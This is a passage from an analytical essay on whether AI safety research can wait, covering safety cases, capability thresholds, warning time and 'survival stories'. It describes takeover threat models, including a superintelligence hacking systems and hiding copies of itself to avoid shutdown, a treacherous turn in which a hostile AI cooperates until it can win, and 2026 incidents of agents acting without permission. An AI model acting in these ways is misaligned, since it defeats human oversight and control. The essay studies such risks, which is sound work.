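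This is a good answer to the claim that future risks have crowded out present ones, but it is weaker as proof that no distraction occurs, because most of the examples are American and from 2023 and 2024. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data might reduce present harm without reducing the risk of extinction, and a researcher who spends a year on one problem can't spend it on the other.

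But even if the Distraction Argument were sound, it wouldn't show that the subject can wait. Someone would still have to compare the harm of neglecting present problems with the harm of starting late on future ones. Some work helps with both. For example, a public record of what AI agents have done without permission is useful to people whose data recently leaked and to anyone watching for early signs of more serious harm.

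Critics have a stronger argument when they point out that acting on a wrong guess can do harm. Newsom said that the bill he vetoed could burden companies and hold back innovation, and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might prove just as disruptive. Byrnes, though he worries about brain-like AI, has also been unenthusiastic about regulating large training runs for now. If the dangerous system turns out to run on a single graphics card, as he guesses it could, a law about giant data centres would be expensive and would not cover it. This is a reason to be more careful with early rules than with early research, since research can also show which rules would be worth having.

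The usual reply to the charge of speculation is that the stakes are very high. Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, argues that people would need very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1 percent chance that within a decade people will develop technology that we can't be confident of surviving.

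That 1 percent is the chance that the technology will exist, which is higher than the chance of disaster. If the technology had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the overall risk would be 1 in 1,000. With eight billion people alive, that is eight million expected deaths, which would justify a large research budget. This estimate is not enough to decide whether a government should fund a laboratory or ban a product, and the essay leaves the form of the response open.

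### Chances to intervene later

Another argument for waiting is that people will have several later chances to stop a dangerous AI. Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply it with energy and chips, so it would want to keep them alive until machines could run the whole economy. That is a long way off, and people could change course at many points before then. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI tried to wipe them out, and would turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it.

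Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligence once someone has built it. They expect it to make money on financial markets, win people over, hack whatever it needs, and hide copies of itself before anyone tries to shut it down. But they infer too quickly from Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence that it would get past each obstacle. Thinking better than people doesn't guarantee that it would defeat people who guard the power supply and have capable AI of their own. Their reasoning also doesn't apply to weaker systems, and late intervention has worked against those. When AISI noticed strange network traffic in July 2026, it stopped every run within an hour.

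They think it is more promising to intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence, but that requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and to agree not to. New models often have abilities that their developers didn't predict, which makes the danger harder to recognise. Agreement is also difficult. No leading company joined the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter proposed. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of several rival companies said they agreed, but saying so didn't bind them to slow down, and Anthropic itself released a stronger model two months later.

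If the critics are right that the best time to act is before such a system exists, that is a reason to start preparing now. Developers can follow the advice "Don't build one" only if they can tell which systems to avoid, and for that they need tests developed beforehand. They also need an agreement that rivals will keep. Work on both the tests and the agreement would have to start before the system is built.

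Swoboda and colleagues also examine an argument from human frailty, that AI threatens our existence only through human failings such as carelessness and malice. On this view, we should deal with those failings and needn't spend much on studying AI takeover. If every decision that ends badly counts as a failing, however, the claim is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. If only some of them count, people have to study how a takeover might happen to find out which ones matter. In the security tests that went wrong at Anthropic, the human failing was a configuration error that connected Claude to the real internet. Someone who had never considered what an agent might do there would have had little reason to check for that error.

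### How much warning people would get

Byrnes made the case for starting early in a reply to Dileep George, a Google DeepMind researcher who works on AI and neuroscience. Both expect powerful AI to learn the way the human cortex does, and George compares LLMs to the airships of the early 1900s, which aeroplanes overtook. But George thinks AI will develop gradually, so people will notice problems and adapt as they arise.

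Byrnes replies that most of the gradual progress will go unnoticed. Few people outside George's field read his papers, even though he believes he is laying the foundations of AGI. A new method will attract attention only when it works better than LLMs and starts to cause trouble. Byrnes thinks the time that matters, from that moment until AI can permanently escape human control, may be a couple of years or even zero. Companies could move all the chips, software and engineers they gathered for LLMs to the new method at once.

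He adds that AI could become more dangerous without causing more problems along the way. People who plan a coup usually wait until they expect to win, so a country doesn't first see a series of increasingly strong attempts. An AI with hostile aims might likewise cooperate until it expects to win. Like Bostrom's treacherous turn, this argument applies only to a system that can plan that far ahead.

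People can also notice a problem without solving it. The Soviet Union ratified a treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s but secretly continued a huge programme to make them. In early 2020, commentators mocked concern about COVID by comparing the deaths so far with deaths from flu, although cases were growing exponentially. Byrnes fears that people will likewise take small AI accidents as proof that AI causes only small accidents.

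Countries can agree quickly once the damage is plain if scientists have already done the research, as they had with the ozone layer. In 1987, only two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the layer. Chemists had worked out the danger in 1974, so the treaty drew on research that began eleven years before that report.

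The incidents of 2026 fit George's expectation better than Byrnes's, because LLM agents gave people a warning by attacking real targets while still far too weak to take over anything. But this shouldn't much reassure a critic who believes that LLMs will never be dangerous. On that view, any danger would come from some other kind of system, which may give no such warning. The more certain someone is that the limits of LLMs will last, the more the case for waiting depends on L3, the premise that nobody will find anything better.

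Byrnes would like researchers to work out how to give brain-like AI safe motives before they work out how it learns. This would be far less burdensome than most regulation, since it mainly asks people like George to change the order of their work. It might also achieve less, because anyone who ignores the request can publish the learning method first. Byrnes thinks researchers already know enough about the brain to begin, though it may be hard to design motives for a machine before knowing how it works.

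### Models that are safe because they are weak

Developers can make good use of a model's present limits in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting over a particular period. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain the main kinds of argument with the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a reliable security firm vouches for its safety (deference).

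An inability argument has six parts:

1. Testers list the ways in which the model, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted it.
2. They design safe substitute tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them couldn't carry out the dangerous plans. One example is answering questions about how to develop biological weapons.
3. The model fails these tasks even after developers train it on examples of people doing them.
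4. That training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as the approval lasts.
6. The testers are about as good at thinking of dangerous plans as real attackers, or the model itself, would be.

This is a more careful version of the argument from present limits. The third part corresponds to L1, the claim that the model lacks an ability, and the second to L4, the claim that the harm requires that ability. L2 narrows from "LLMs will always lack it" to "this model will lack it until the next review". L3 is no longer needed, because any other system needs its own safety case. A model's failure on a test can therefore be strong evidence about that model this winter, even if it is weak evidence about AI in 2040.

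The evidence goes out of date even if the model stays the same, because people keep finding better scaffolding for it. If the developer has published the weights, users can also train the model further, and nobody can withdraw the model when it becomes dangerous. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety, for example by checking that the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks.

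How long a safety margin lasts depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a plan becomes feasible when a model's time horizon is 16 times longer than it is now, which is four doublings. The margin will last 28 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 16 months if it doubles every four. It will be shorter still if the current horizon has been underestimated. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an upper bound of 66. If the true figure were 66 hours, the 16-month margin would be nearly ten months shorter.

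Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong for weak models but a poor basis for approving powerful ones. An AI that could do half of a large economy's mental work, measured by value, would probably have some of the abilities the tests look for, such as earning enough money online to run and copy itself.

Anthropic tests its models against two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and it can now make an inability argument only for the higher one. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and held this judgement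 "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic could no longer argue that the model was too weak to help with known weapons, so it relied on controls instead. The version for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has safeguards that block certain biology tasks, and only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly. For new weapons, the company could still point to something the model could not do.

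In November Anthropic judged that the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His doubt is reasonable because a test measures a model that already exists. A result below the threshold is a guide to the next model only if the gain in ability from one model to the next is smaller than the remaining gap. Some gains are large, and METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had more than doubled the previous model's time horizon.

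A safety case can also weaken because of new evidence about how models behave, even when their abilities have not changed. In the same September document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Speed, scale and direction

According to Dan Williams, people who expect superintelligence soon make three claims: AI will take over most of the work of improving AI within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. He thinks the strongest objections are only to the speed and scale of these changes, not their direction. If these objections are right, self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and the transformation more gradual.

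This fits most of the stronger objections to the capability premise. Slow drug trials and Thorstad's doubts about continued growth are reasons to expect less capability, or to expect it later. Van Rooij and colleagues, in their theorem, and Landgrebe and Smith, in their book, do dispute the direction, but each argument depends on a step they haven't established. Pinker, whom Williams counts among the responsible sceptics, is harder to fit because he denies that there is a single direction. He expects engineers to build better gadgets rather than an all-purpose mind, but a few of those gadgets could be enough for a risk argument.

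Disagreement about how soon dangerous systems will arrive may not affect whether preparation can wait. If preparation takes ten years, someone who expects these systems in three years should start now, and so should a sceptic who expects them in nine. A sceptic who expects them in forty years can wait for thirty, but only if that forecast is reliable.

The sceptics' case is stronger on scale, because a less powerful AI is easier to stop and a slower transformation gives people more warnings and more chances to act on them. AI could also develop in the direction Williams describes but level off before it became dangerous, so being right about the direction doesn't establish the risk. Williams himself claims only that he knows of no decisive argument against the people who expect superintelligence soon, and that the possibility that they are right should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

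### Surviving on a plateau

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026) considers the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. The paper examines four "survival stories" in which one of these premises is false. In two of them, AI stops advancing before it becomes extremely powerful, either because the science proves too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). In the third, AI becomes extremely powerful but does not have the goal of destroying humanity. In the fourth, some systems may have that goal, but people reliably detect and disable them.

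A technical plateau is the only one of the four under which people can wait. Cappelen and colleagues write that it "requires very little of us", and safety research could then concentrate on less dramatic harm. But their definition is strict. The plateau has to last for thousands of years, and it must rule out superintelligence, millions of human-level AIs in charge of weapons and much of the economy, and even AI that would enable terrorists to destroy humanity. In a reply to their critics, they add that a scenario in which fairly weak AI brought about extinction over several centuries wouldn't count as a technical plateau either.

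Today's limits are weak evidence that AI will stay limited for thousands of years. Marcus and others argue that making language models larger can't produce planning, and Cappelen and colleagues answer that this may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years. Someone deciding whether to fund safety research this year could justify waiting with a shorter plateau, as long as it lasted longer than the preparation would take. But a temporary plateau only postpones the problem, and the delay is valuable only if people use it to prepare.

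Their model also shows how confident we must be in a technical plateau to justify waiting. Suppose each of the other three stories has a 50 percent chance of saving us if the earlier ones fail. The chance of disaster without a plateau is then 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. To bring the overall risk below 1 in 1,000, the plateau has to be more than 99 percent likely. Leonard Dung objected that the model leaves out other ways to survive, such as friendly AIs holding hostile ones in check, so it gives an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, though they doubt the overestimate is large.

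A cultural plateau is much harder to achieve, because governments would have to believe that the danger was real, decide that it outweighed the benefits, and trust one another to keep to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues quote Amodei as saying in 2024, "Right now, we don't have an emergency." They think an accident is one of the likelier routes to a ban, provided it is large, clearly caused by AI, and hard to blame on a flaw that engineers could fix. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but air pollution kills about seven million people a year and nobody has banned the machines that cause it. The AI incidents of 2026 did too little damage to have the same effect as the Hindenburg.

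A moderate accident in 2030 might build support for a ban that would stop a fatal one in 2040, so safety measures that prevent the first accident may also prevent the ban. Cappelen and colleagues recommend preparing to turn any accidents that do occur into support for a ban. They don't recommend causing accidents or letting every one happen. The preparation would have to include a way to enforce the ban, perhaps by tracking the specialised chips that large models need. It also has to happen early, because AI will be much harder to give up once a country has built it into its economy and daily life.
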